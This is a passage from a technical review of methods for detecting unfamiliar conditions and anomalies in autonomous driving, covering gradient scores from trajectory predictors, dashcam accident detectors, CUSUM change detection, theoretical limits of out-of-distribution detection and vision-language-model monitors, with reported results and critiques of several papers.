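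For each new scene on the road, the detector again forecasts the second half of the observed track and compares the forecast with the recorded positions. Both halves lie in the past, so the detector needs no human labels or knowledge of the future. The resulting loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the recorded positions.

The loss itself is not the score. The detector calculates the *gradient*, which shows how the loss would change if each number entering the decoder's last layer changed slightly. If these numbers are h₁ to hₙ, the score is the length of the gradient:

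score = √[(∂L/∂h₁)² + … + (∂L/∂hₙ)²]

De Vita and colleagues interpret this as a measure of how much the network's internal description of the scene would have to change to fit the recorded movement.

A simplified case shows how the loss and the gradient can differ. Suppose the decoder forecasts one coordinate with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the recorded value is y. Apart from a constant, the loss is

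L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

and its derivative with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ². If a cautious forecast has a spread of 1 metre and misses by 1 metre, the loss is 0.5 and the derivative has size 1. If a confident forecast has a spread of 0.2 metres and misses by 0.2 metres, the loss falls to −1.11 but the derivative has size 5. (The derivative with respect to σ is zero in both cases, because the miss equals the spread.) The last layer's weights carry this derivative back to its input. With the same weights, the confident forecast would therefore get a score five times as high, despite its lower loss.

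This makes the gradient better at detecting unfamiliar traffic when a predictor is confident but slightly wrong. It could also cause false alarms, since the confident forecast in the example missed by a normal amount for its spread.

The gradient score reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues compared their method with two autoencoders, one that rebuilds the whole track and one that fills in randomly hidden positions. The table shows the AUROC on Shifts for gradients taken at different places in each network and for the loss alone. (The paper gives the main result as 70.9%, 71.0% or 71.3% in different places.)

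| Network's task | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at encoder features | Gradient over all parameters | Loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole track | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Fill in hidden positions | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| Forecast the second half | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

The loss was no better than chance for any task. Forecasting gave the best result in every column, but by a large margin only at the last layer. The method therefore depends heavily on one combination of task and layer, which may not perform best on other recordings of new cities and weather.

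De Vita and colleagues compare their result with the mixture model's 56.8%. But Wiederer and colleagues had also reported 59.3% for a mixture model on a predictor whose spread was fixed at one. The improvement over the best earlier figure is therefore about 12 percentage points instead of 14, which is still large for this data.

An AUROC of 71% is still too low for judging single scenes. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 19% of OOD scenes. But rain and unfamiliar cities last for more than one scene, so a detector could average its scores over several. Averaging over 25 independent scenes would raise the share caught to about 99%. The real gain would be smaller because scenes from one drive resemble one another.

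### Is a missing right turn an abnormal event?

Recordings of real abnormal manoeuvres are scarce. De Vita and colleagues therefore created artificial OOD cases from Argoverse, a collection of ordinary traffic, by removing a type of movement from the training data and treating it as OOD in the test. They trained a separate predictor for each experiment. The comparison methods all used the encoder's features. Among them, kernel density estimation adds up small bell curves around the training examples, and an isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate a scene from the others.

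| Removed from training | Kernel density | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast driving | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

This design has an advantage over Shifts because the label describes the movement itself, so a detector can't succeed by recognising Tel Aviv's road layout. The experiment also resembles a problem developers face when a rare but legal manoeuvre is missing from their recordings.

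A right turn, though, is a weak stand-in for an abnormal event. It is smooth, follows a lane, and is expected by other drivers. It is also nearly the mirror image of a left turn, which remained in the training data. A detector that recognises right turns might still miss a car that spins on ice or swerves across a junction, breaking the usual relation between speed, direction and road. Another detector might miss right turns but recognise a violent swerve, which may be easier to detect than a careful turn. Feng and colleagues' optical-flow tests had the same problem because they counted turns at junctions as OOD.

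The threshold for "fast" was also low. De Vita and colleagues removed every track whose top speed exceeded the median, so about half of ordinary traffic counted as abnormally fast.

Their rule for turns also removed tracks without turns. It adds up a quantity that is positive for left turns, negative for right turns and zero for straight driving. The cut-off printed for the right-turn experiment removes every track with a total below 1, including those of cars that drive straight on. The total also depends on speed. A 90-degree left turn scores about 1.57 at 36 km/h but only 0.39 at 18 km/h, so the cut-off would remove a slow left turn along with the right turns.

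Removing so much data seems to have damaged the predictors. De Vita and colleagues report that OOD scenes on Argoverse often had smaller gradients than in-distribution ones, the opposite of what the method assumes, and that results varied more between training runs than on Shifts. They suggest that training did not converge properly. If OOD scores were generally smaller, an AUROC above 70% is hard to explain unless they treated low scores as a sign of OOD scenes. Engineers could not know in advance whether a new kind of event would produce high or low scores, but they could raise an alarm for both, as with fog and reconstruction error.

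A more convincing test would train the predictor on the full dataset and use staged or simulated swerves, skids and wrong-way driving as the OOD scenes.

### One second before a collision

De Vita and colleagues came closer to this in Highway, a simple traffic simulator. They trained a driving program by trial and error on three tasks: merging, crossing an intersection and using a roundabout. The detector learned from 10,000 collision-free episodes. They tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, scoring each collision episode one second before impact.

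| Task | Autoencoder | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

These AUROCs are much higher than those on recorded traffic. One second before a crash, movement in the simulator is probably already very different from movement in safe episodes, and on the merging task even a plain autoencoder detected it. The intersection result is more informative because the other methods did poorly there.

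The score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, so it could be computed at every step. But the test scored collision episodes at a moment chosen with knowledge of the crash. A detector on the road has to score every moment, and brief peaks in the score during safe driving would count as false alarms.

### Accidents in dashcam video

Researchers had been looking for abnormal movement in tracked objects, mostly in dashcam video, for some years before the gradient method. In *When, Where, and What?*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced DoTA, a dataset of 4,677 accident clips from YouTube channels. Three people labelled each clip, marking the start of the abnormal event as the moment it became inevitable, so a detector that reacts only to the impact scores lower.

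Their trajectory method draws a box around each road user and uses a network trained on the normal frames before the accidents to predict where the box will move. It then measures whether successive predictions for the same moment agree, rather than how wrong they are.

Suppose the network predicts one second ahead at ten frames a second. For each frame, it has made ten predictions of where a given car should be, the oldest a second ago and the newest a tenth of a second ago. If the car drives steadily, all ten might place its centre at 40% of the image width, so their standard deviation is zero. If the car swerved half a second ago, the five predictions made before the swerve may still place it at 40% while the five made since place it at 50%, which raises the standard deviation to five percentage points. The method calculates the standard deviation for the position, width and height of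 every box and averages the results.

The trajectory method reached an AUROC of 69.2% on DoTA, slightly more than the 67.5% of a network that predicts the next video frame. Combining the two gave 73.0%, and a network trained on labelled accidents reached 78.0%. The trajectory method was considerably better than frame prediction at locating the road users involved. On a stricter measure, in which Yao and colleagues weighted each correct alarm by the share of the anomaly score that fell on those road users, it scored 43.3% and frame prediction 24.4%, because frame prediction also responded to trees and other background.

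Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* that the 2020 figures were too optimistic. Earlier studies often rescaled the scores in each clip to run from 0 to 1. For example, the score might rise from 0.3 in normal driving to 0.7 in the accident in one clip, and from 1.0 to 2.0 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the first accident also flags all the normal driving in the second clip. After rescaling, both accidents score 1, all normal driving scores 0, and the AUROC is 100%. Rescaling in effect uses the knowledge that each clip contains an accident, and a car can't do it because it would need the scores from the rest of the clip.

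Without rescaling, and with the clips that Yao and colleagues had left out included, the trajectory method's AUROC was 65.0%. It performed worst when the car carrying the camera had the accident alone. When that car went out of control and left the road, the AUROC was 44.1%, below chance, because there was often no other road user to track.

Ji and colleagues' detector, Xen, combines three components. One monitors the whole scene, one predicts the movement of individual road users, and one models how pairs of road users normally move relative to each other. The third helps when two cars drift slowly together until they touch, since each car's movement on its own is smooth and easy to predict. A Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate as noisy measurements arrive, merges the components' scores.

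Xen reached 75.1% overall. It scored 77.9% on accidents that involved the camera car and 71.3% on accidents between other road users, which are often distant or partly hidden. The whole-scene component reached 71.4% alone, and adding the component for pairs raised this to 73.9%.

Ji and colleagues also corrected the consistency score for distance. A swerve by a distant car moves its box by only a few pixels, so they measure the disagreement between predictions relative to the height of the box. This raised the AUROC of the component for individual road users from 66.7% to 68.4%. (The printed formula multiplies by the height, but their explanation requires dividing by it.)

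The best recent results on DoTA come from detectors that don't track anything. In *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models*, Orlova, Kerssies and colleagues (2025) added a single layer to general-purpose video networks and trained them on 16-frame windows from videos of labelled accidents. The networks matched or surpassed the best specialised detectors, including those that combine trajectories with appearance and depth, and ran faster. The most useful pretraining task was filling in hidden parts of videos, first with general footage and then with ordinary driving.

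This comparison favours the video networks in one respect, because they learned from examples of accidents while Yao's and Ji's trajectory methods learned only from normal driving. The video networks may find it harder to detect accidents unlike those in their training clips. Trajectory scores also need little computation if the car already tracks its surroundings. In Xen, the component for individual road users needs about one five-thousandth as many calculations as the component for the whole scene, not counting the tracking and optical flow.

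Some dangerous situations produce no unusual trajectory. A child running along a pavement moves in much the same way whether a parent is running alongside or the child is running away from the parent towards the road. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built a collection of mostly simulated clips around such cases, including a person being carried off and a dog leaving its owner. They tested 11 video anomaly detectors and report that methods that do well on abnormal movement did worse on these scenes. A detector could use relative positions to tell that the child and the parent are moving apart, but it would also need to recognise them as parent and child. This is one reason for the interest in monitors based on vision-language models.

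## Why is a shift hard to detect reliably in a stream of sensor data?

Most of the detectors described so far assign a single score to each frame, window or traffic scene. On the road, these scores arrive ten or twenty times a second for hours, and after each one the detector must decide whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. The data follow one distribution until an unknown moment, the change point, and a different one afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change point, with few false alarms before it.

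### Adding up weak evidence

Scores fluctuate during ordinary driving, so a single high score is weak evidence of a shift, while a run of moderately high scores can be strong evidence. CUSUM, the running sum from the braking test, adds this evidence up. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. For a score xₜ, its general form is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − offset)

Suppose the offset is 1, the alarm threshold is 5 and the scores are 0.5, 0.8, 3, 3 and 3. The first two scores are below the offset, so CUSUM keeps the sum at 0 instead of letting it go negative. The next three scores add 2 each, taking the sum to 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm comes at the third high score. If the scores had returned to 0.5 after a single 3, the sum would have fallen from 2 back to 0 in four steps.

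The reset matters on long drives. Without it, a thousand ordinary scores of 0.5 would lower the sum to −500, and it would then take 253 foggy readings with a score of 3 to raise the sum above 5, instead of the three needed with the reset.

The offset determines which shifts the detector can find. It has to be above the average score in normal driving, because otherwise the sum climbs when nothing has changed, and below the average score after the shift. If scores average 0.6 in normal driving and 0.9 in drizzle, a detector with an offset of 1 will rarely respond to the drizzle, however long it lasts.

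CUSUM improves most on a detector that judges each score alone when the shift is small. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a shift raises the mean to 1, and the engineers accept one false alarm an hour at ten scores a second. A detector that judges each score alone needs a threshold of about 4.03, which only one in 36,000 ordinary scores exceeds. After the shift, about one score in 820 exceeds it, so the average wait is 82 seconds. CUSUM with an offset of 0.5 detects the same shift in about two seconds.

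### The price of fewer false alarms

Any detector that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is a poor measure. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that this probability isn't well defined when the change happens at a fixed but unknown time. Researchers instead use the *mean time to false alarm*, the expected running time before an alarm when nothing has changed.

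Detection delay depends on when the shift comes and on the scores just before it. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed using the *worst-case delay*, which is the largest expected delay over every possible change point and every possible history before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that the worst case is used because no detector with a given mean time to false alarm has the shortest expected delay for every change point. A detector that is extra sensitive during its third minute will detect a shift sooner if it comes then, but it has to be less sensitive at other times to keep the same mean time to false alarm. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero. If ordinary fluctuations had left it at 4 in the example above, the first score of 3 would have triggered the alarm.

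Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal by this measure when false alarms are rare. Its delay is then roughly

worst-case delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scores after the shift from those before it. For two bell curves of equal width, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The table applies the formula to ten independent scores a second.

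| Shift in the average score | One false alarm an hour | One a day | One in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 8.4 s | 10.9 s | 13.9 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.1 s | 2.7 s | 3.5 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |

Cutting false alarms from one an hour to one every 1,000 hours lengthens the detection delay by only about two thirds, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. Improving the score therefore usually shortens the delay more than tolerating more false alarms does.

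Cai and Koutsoukos faced the same trade-off between false alarms and delay in their simulated braking test. With five VAE reconstructions per frame, raising the CUSUM threshold from 42 to 49 removed the only two false alarms and added two frames, or a tenth of a second, to the average delay. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that designers can instead limit the loss from delay first, then minimise the loss from false alarms. For a car, the limit on delay would be based on its braking distance.

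In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), CUSUM detects a change after 60 samples, which is two months for daily data and one second at 60 samples a second. A faster camera would shorten the delay in the same way only if each frame added new evidence, which neighbouring video frames rarely do.

*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) describes the classical theory, which assumes that scores before the change are independent and share one distribution. Suppose instead that every scene lasts one second and produces ten identical scores. In the bell-curve example, the CUSUM threshold for one false alarm an hour is about 10.5. An ordinary scene with a score of 1.6 adds 1.1 ten times, or 11 in total, and triggers an alarm by itself. About one ordinary scene in 17 scores high enough to do this, so false alarms would come every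 17 seconds or sooner on average. Engineers can raise the threshold or use fewer frames, but either change makes the detector slower than the table suggests.

### Ordinary traffic changes too

The assumption of a single ordinary distribution also fails in traffic, because a quiet road and a crowded junction produce different scores. Guo and Su studied the errors of trajectory predictors, measured mainly as the average distance between another vehicle's predicted and actual positions. They found that errors in ordinary traffic switch between a low mode and a high mode. The high mode appears in dense traffic, when something blocks the view, or during abrupt manoeuvres.

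They modelled this with a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state can change at random at each step and each state produces its own range of errors. Two states fitted best on all three of their datasets: NGSIM (American highways), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (Beijing). The probability of switching at each step was 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway, 0.32 in stop-and-go traffic, 0.50 at junctions with traffic lights and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians.

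If the probability of switching modes is the same in both directions, 0.15 means that each mode lasts almost seven steps on average. At 0.50, the current mode doesn't help predict the next one, and at 0.91 the mode switches at nearly every step. Guo and Su say the high-error mode persists for several steps, but this fits their highway figures much better than their city ones.

A simple CUSUM can wrongly flag the high mode as a shift. The scores in the worked example (0.5, 0.8, 3, 3 and 3) could equally come from an ordinary car reaching a busy junction. Raising the offset to 3 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then miss any shift that raises low errors to 2.

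Guo and Su's detector compares the errors and their order with those in the training data. It collects errors in blocks of 50 and pairs each error with the one before it. A stream that alternates between errors of 0.5 metres and 2 metres contains the same errors, in the same proportions, as a stream that stays at 0.5 metres for ten steps and then at 2 metres for ten. But every pair in the alternating stream contains one low and one high error, while most pairs in the other stream contain two equal errors.

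The detector then measures how far the block's pairs are from a reference set of pairs, using the *maximum mean discrepancy*. This distance relies on a kernel, a function that gives two pairs a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. With Guo and Su's bell-shaped kernel, whose width is 0.8, the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 2.2) have a similarity of about 0.14. The distance D is given by

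D² = average similarity within the block + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

If these averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.63, D is 0.2. If the errors grow and the similarity between block and reference falls from 0.63 to 0.4, D rises to about 0.7. For each block, CUSUM subtracts an offset from D and adds the result to a running sum. The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

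Guo and Su adapt two guarantees from earlier work on hidden Markov models. The mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the bound on the worst-case delay grows only in proportion to it. The delay bound holds even when the distribution after the shift is unknown, which is useful because nobody can list every kind of bad weather in advance. However, the shift must be fairly large. With blocks of 50, the formula gives a usable bound only if the shift raises D above about 0.25, five times its average on ordinary blocks.

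The offset of 0.05 weakens the guarantee on false alarms because it equals the average D on ordinary blocks. The sum therefore has no drift in normal operation, although the paper states that it drifts downwards. Without downward drift, the mean time to false alarm grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. A slightly larger offset would fix this but lengthen the detection delay.

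The table shows the AUROC of Guo and Su's detector and of the methods they compared it with.

| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of each error | 71% | 64% | 58% |
| Gaussian mixture, each error alone | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Classical CUSUM | 82% | 76% | 69% |
| CUSUM with a Gaussian mixture | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| CUSUM adjusted for each error mode | 88% | 82% | 77% |
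| Blocks of paired errors | 93% | 89% | 84% |

Even classical CUSUM beat both methods that judge each error alone, by at least seven percentage points on every dataset. Adding the pairs and blocks gave a further gain of five to seven points over the next-best CUSUM variant. All methods did worse in dense city traffic, where ordinary errors vary most. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of shifted data, Guo and Su's detector also wrongly flags 24% of ordinary data on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape.

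These results come from artificial shifts. Guo and Su moved the recorded positions of vehicles by up to one metre, and by half a metre on average, while keeping speeds and accelerations plausible. They present this as the visible effect of hazards such as snow-covered roads or failing sensors, but no recording in the test contains snow. The changes raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. A detector that monitors prediction errors can pick up such a large increase more easily than the smaller or slower one that real snow may produce.

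The reported delays are difficult to interpret. Guo and Su give a worst-case delay of about 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the next-best method. But a detector that checks once every 50 steps can't respond to a change at the start of a block until the block ends. Guo and Su mention a sliding window in a note on computation, which could explain the shorter delay, although their guarantees cover separate blocks. They measured the delays at a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2", without a unit, and two steps would make no sense for blocks of 50. If the figure is a base-ten logarithm, it means about 100 steps, or a false alarm roughly every ten seconds at ten steps a second.

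The method also has to wait for the errors, because a car can compute the full error of a three-second prediction only after those three seconds have passed. At ten steps a second, a block of 50 errors takes another five seconds to fill. The first block containing only predictions made after the shift is therefore complete about eight seconds after the shift begins, when a car at 108 km/h has travelled 240 metres. A large shift could trigger an alarm earlier, because errors start to rise as soon as the predicted period overlaps with the new conditions. Engineers can also monitor shorter predictions, which give quicker but weaker evidence, or make the network forecast a part of the past that the car has already observed, as De Vita and colleagues do.

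### Weather has no clear starting point

Quickest change detection assumes that the distribution changes at one moment, but rain and fog usually build up over minutes. Researchers therefore have to choose which moment to count as the start of the shift, and the measured detection delay depends on that choice.

In the braking test, Cai and Koutsoukos count the delay from the frame in which the rain setting passes 20, the limit of their training data. If an episode starts at a setting of 5 and the rain rises by 0.25 a frame from frame 20 onwards, the setting passes 20 at frame 80. An alarm at frame 98 then has a delay of 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds. Measured from when the rain began to increase, the delay is 78 frames, or 3.9 seconds. Ramakrishna and colleagues used a limit of 50 in the same simulator, and the same alarm would be false under that limit.

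Counting from the edge of the training data is sensible, but that edge is hard to locate for real weather. Real weather has no intensity setting from 0 to 100, and training recordings usually become scarcer as rain gets heavier instead of stopping at a sharp limit.

When the weather worsens more slowly, CUSUM takes longer to raise an alarm, but conditions are milder when it does. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the average score, once it has passed the offset, keeps rising by 0.01 per reading. The sum reaches the threshold after about 32 readings, when the average score is 0.3 above the offset. If the score rises ten times more slowly, the alarm takes about 100 readings, but the average score is then only 0.1 above the offset. A test on gradually worsening rain should therefore report both how heavy the rain was at the alarm and how many seconds had passed.

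Slow change is a more serious problem for a detector that keeps updating its baseline. For example, a detector might subtract the average of the last 100 scores from each new score while rain raises the scores by 0.01 per reading. The average lags the current score by about 50 readings, so the difference stays near 0.5. With an offset of 1, the detector will rarely raise an alarm, even after the score has risen by 10. A detector that compares each score with a fixed reference from before the rain would raise an alarm after about 130 readings.

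The method that Martinez Gil and colleagues developed for industrial signals can adjust to a shift instead of flagging it, through both its calibration weights and its forecasts. Its forecasting models predict each new value from 52 earlier readings. At ten readings a second, a shift fills this history after little more than five seconds, and the models then predict unfamiliar readings from other unfamiliar readings. One of their simulated tests checks that the p-values stay well calibrated through gradual and abrupt shifts. For a car driving into fog, this would mean that the detector treats the fog as ordinary.

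Engineers can run a fixed and an adaptive detector side by side. The adaptive one responds to sudden changes even when the camera has aged since calibration, and the fixed one responds to slow changes that the adaptive one comes to treat as normal. Engineers still have to update the fixed reference occasionally, preferably between drives and after checking that the driving model still performs well on the new recordings.

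### New scenery is often harmless

Cai and Koutsoukos expect a detector to keep encountering unfamiliar objects like their speed-limit sign even if developers add more training data. A running sum handles such objects poorly when they stay in view. At 50 km/h, a sign visible from 40 metres appears in about 29 frames at ten frames a second. If each frame scores 3 and the offset is 1, the sign adds 58 to the sum, far above the threshold of 5.

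The engineers could raise the threshold to 58, but fog with the same scores would then trigger the alarm after 30 frames instead of three. The scores from the sign and the fog are identical for the first three seconds, so a detector that uses only these scores can't tell them apart until the sign has passed.

The necessary wait also depends on speed, since the sign stays in view twice as long at 25 km/h. One remedy is to update the sum by distance, for example once every five metres. The sign then adds 16 to the sum over eight updates at any speed. With a threshold of 16, fog triggers an alarm after 45 metres, which takes 3.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.5 seconds at 108 km/h. Updating by distance wouldn't help in a region where the unfamiliar signs stand every 30 metres. The developers would have to add those signs to the training and calibration data.

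Some unfamiliar input warrants an alarm even though the car handles it safely. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors flagged 105 episodes of the painted-line attack described earlier, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The researchers leave open whether a detector could tell the harmful lines from the harmless ones using the images alone.

### No detector works against every shift

Better scores and longer windows help against particular shifts, but engineering cannot remove every limit on detection. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for any test of single inputs, there are shifts it detects no better than chance, even if the test uses the exact training distribution.

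The argument works because a score reduces an input to one number, so many different inputs share the same score. Someone who wants to defeat the detector can change the inputs while keeping the distribution of scores the same. For example, suppose a detector scores each frame by its average brightness, and a mechanic mounts the camera upside down. Every frame keeps its brightness, so the distribution of scores is unchanged and the AUROC is 50%. A detector based on edges or learned features would probably detect the upside-down road, but other changes would leave its scores unaffected.

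A longer stream doesn't remove this blind spot if the detector uses only the scores. CUSUM applied to average brightness won't detect an upside-down picture even after an hour, because flipping a picture doesn't change its average brightness. A stream helps when the detector also uses information that single frames lack. Suppose the training recordings contain equal shares of ten streets, and a fault makes the system replay frames from only one of them. Each frame looks ordinary, but if the car chose streets at random, the chance that ten frames from ten different days would all show the same street is one in a billion.

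Zhang and colleagues limit their result to tests of one input at a time, but the same reasoning applies to windows if one treats a whole window as a single input. CODiT, for instance, can't detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged. The theorem doesn't imply that such shifts are common or that they will occur on the road.

Their second result is that every detector will make errors if some inputs can come from both the training distribution and the shifted one. Suppose the rain setting varies evenly from 0 to 20 in training and from 10 to 40 on the road, and a perfect instrument measures it. Flagging everything above 20 gives no false alarms but misses a third of the shifted frames. Lowering the threshold to 10 catches them all but also flags half of ordinary driving.

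When the distributions of ordinary and unfamiliar data overlap, a detector with a wrong model of ordinary data can beat one with a perfect model. The best score for telling two distributions apart is the ratio of their densities, and a perfect model of ordinary driving gives only one of those densities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods of the house-number pictures mentioned earlier to errors in the models' estimates rather than to overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles.

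### What more training data can achieve

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from ordinary examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best detector in its family as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and shifted distributions in a given collection. Their shifted data contain new classes of object, but detecting unfamiliar weather involves the same central difficulty of separating two distributions after seeing only one.

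If the collection includes every possible pair, detection isn't learnable except in trivial cases, again because of overlap. A slightly hazy frame might come from clear-weather driving or from the edge of a fog bank, and the best decision depends on how common fog is, which can't be learned from ordinary training data.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for many families of classifiers, detection can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and shifted data don't overlap. A region with no training data might contain ordinary driving that nobody has recorded yet, or it might contain the shifted data, and a finite set of recordings isn't enough to tell which.

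For fully connected neural networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. A digital camera meets this condition, but with 256 levels for each pixel value, there are about 10 to the power of 362,500 possible colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Learning is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a realistic number of recordings will be enough.

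Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to commonly used evaluation measures and again find that detection can be learned in some cases but not in others.

Detection becomes learnable if every shifted input lies more than some distance τ from every ordinary one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a simple procedure for this case. Any input within τ of a training example must be ordinary, so the detector accepts it and flags everything else. It never misses a shifted input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of ordinary driving. The memory bank described earlier works in much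 the same way.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learning. In *uniform* learning, engineers can calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough for every case in the collection. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. A minimum distance guarantees non-uniform learning, and uniform learning too if the ordinary inputs lie within a region of known size. Without a minimum distance, similar results hold if there is no overlap and the density of either distribution changes smoothly. If the only assumption is that there is no overlap, even non-uniform learning can be impossible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

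Even the favourable cases can require far more data than is practical to collect. Suppose ordinary driving varies along ten independent features, and the detector needs a recording for every combination of ten levels of each. Recording all ten billion combinations at ten frames a second would take more than 30 years of driving, even if none ever repeated. Real driving features depend on one another, which reduces the number of combinations. Using fewer features also reduces it, which gives an advantage to detectors that compress each frame to a few informative features.

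Gradual weather doesn't satisfy the minimum-distance condition, because haze can take any density between clear air and thick fog. Engineers can create a gap by defining which conditions the detector must catch. For example, they could count visibility above 200 metres as ordinary, require the detector to flag fog that reduces visibility below 50 metres, and accept either response in between. If the ordinary and foggy frames are also far enough apart in the features that the detector uses, the positive results apply, and the team can check the claim with recordings of real fog. The driving system must still handle visibility between 50 and 200 metres without relying on an alarm.

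## Can vision-language models and world models detect what other detectors miss?

Most detectors described so far learn what is ordinary only from recordings of driving, so they lack the wider knowledge needed to tell that a car can ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard but must obey a sign that closes a motorway ramp. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after its cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

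A *vision-language model* learns from a very large set of images paired with text and can answer written questions about a new image, so it may recognise a situation that the fleet has never recorded. A *world model* learns to predict what the sensors will record next, and its prediction error measures how unexpected the new data are.

### Asking whether a scene makes sense

Researchers mostly use vision-language models to find *semantic anomalies*, in which familiar objects appear in a place or combination that changes their meaning, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, found that asking a model directly whether a scene is anomalous is unreliable. Their method has the model describe, in turn, the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. The model then receives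 the image again with these descriptions and decides whether anything is out of place. This raised recall by about 18.5 percentage points.

Five queries per image take too long for a moving car, so the researchers used the method to label real driving photographs, then trained a smaller model on the labeled photographs to answer in one step. On a balanced test set of 1,020 images, the smaller model caught 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of all images correctly, which implies false alarms on about 3% of normal images.

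These results on real photographs are strong, but the training and test images came from the same collection, and a vision-language model drafted the labels before people corrected them. Only 18.3% of the anomalous images involved weather, light or visibility, so the overall figures are weak evidence of performance in fog. Brusnicki and colleagues also assessed single images and excluded changes over time, because vision-language models had handled these poorly in earlier experiments.

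The SENSE-VAD clips from Nguyen and colleagues depend on such changes, for example when a child runs away from a guardian. Each of the 15 anomaly types has a matching normal clip in the same simulated setting. On the 60 test clips, none of the 11 detectors exceeded an AUROC of 57.2%. The six that use language or vision-language models scored between 39.6% and 50.8%, no better than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on 220 frames with an anomaly and 80 without. It reported danger in all 300 frames when asked whether the scene contained anything dangerous or unusual. When asked what the car should do, it mentioned an anomaly for 63.6% of the anomalous frames and 81.2% of the normal ones.

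They conclude that better prompts alone can't solve the problem, but their evidence is thin. They tested one small model with four types of question and showed it single frames, in which a child running away from a parent can look the same as a child running ahead of one.

### Comparing the required action with the actual one

A strange scene doesn't always call for an alarm. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard rather than brake hard for it. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) therefore judges the car's action together with the scene.

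Their monitor first gives a vision-language model 2.5 seconds of video, ending 2.5 seconds before the clip does so that the outcome isn't shown. The model chooses the action that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with a short description of what the car did, such as "slowed" or "stopped". If the choice is "stop", the monitor flags an anomaly unless the car stopped or waited.

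They tested it on 235 clips, of which 110 showed a wrong action. The monitor was right on 83.0% of the clips, compared with 74.5% for a single-stage baseline in which the same model judged the video directly. It missed 25 anomalies instead of 51, so recall rose from 0.536 to 0.773. But it raised 15 false alarms instead of nine, so specificity, the share of normal clips that raise no alarm, fell from 0.928 to 0.880.

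The monitor was much better at detecting unnecessary reactions than missed hazards. In a variant where people marked the end of the viewing window by hand, it detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. Working out how the car should respond to an unusual hazard was harder than comparing that response with what the car did. When the model had chosen an acceptable action, the final verdict was right on 180 of 181 clips.

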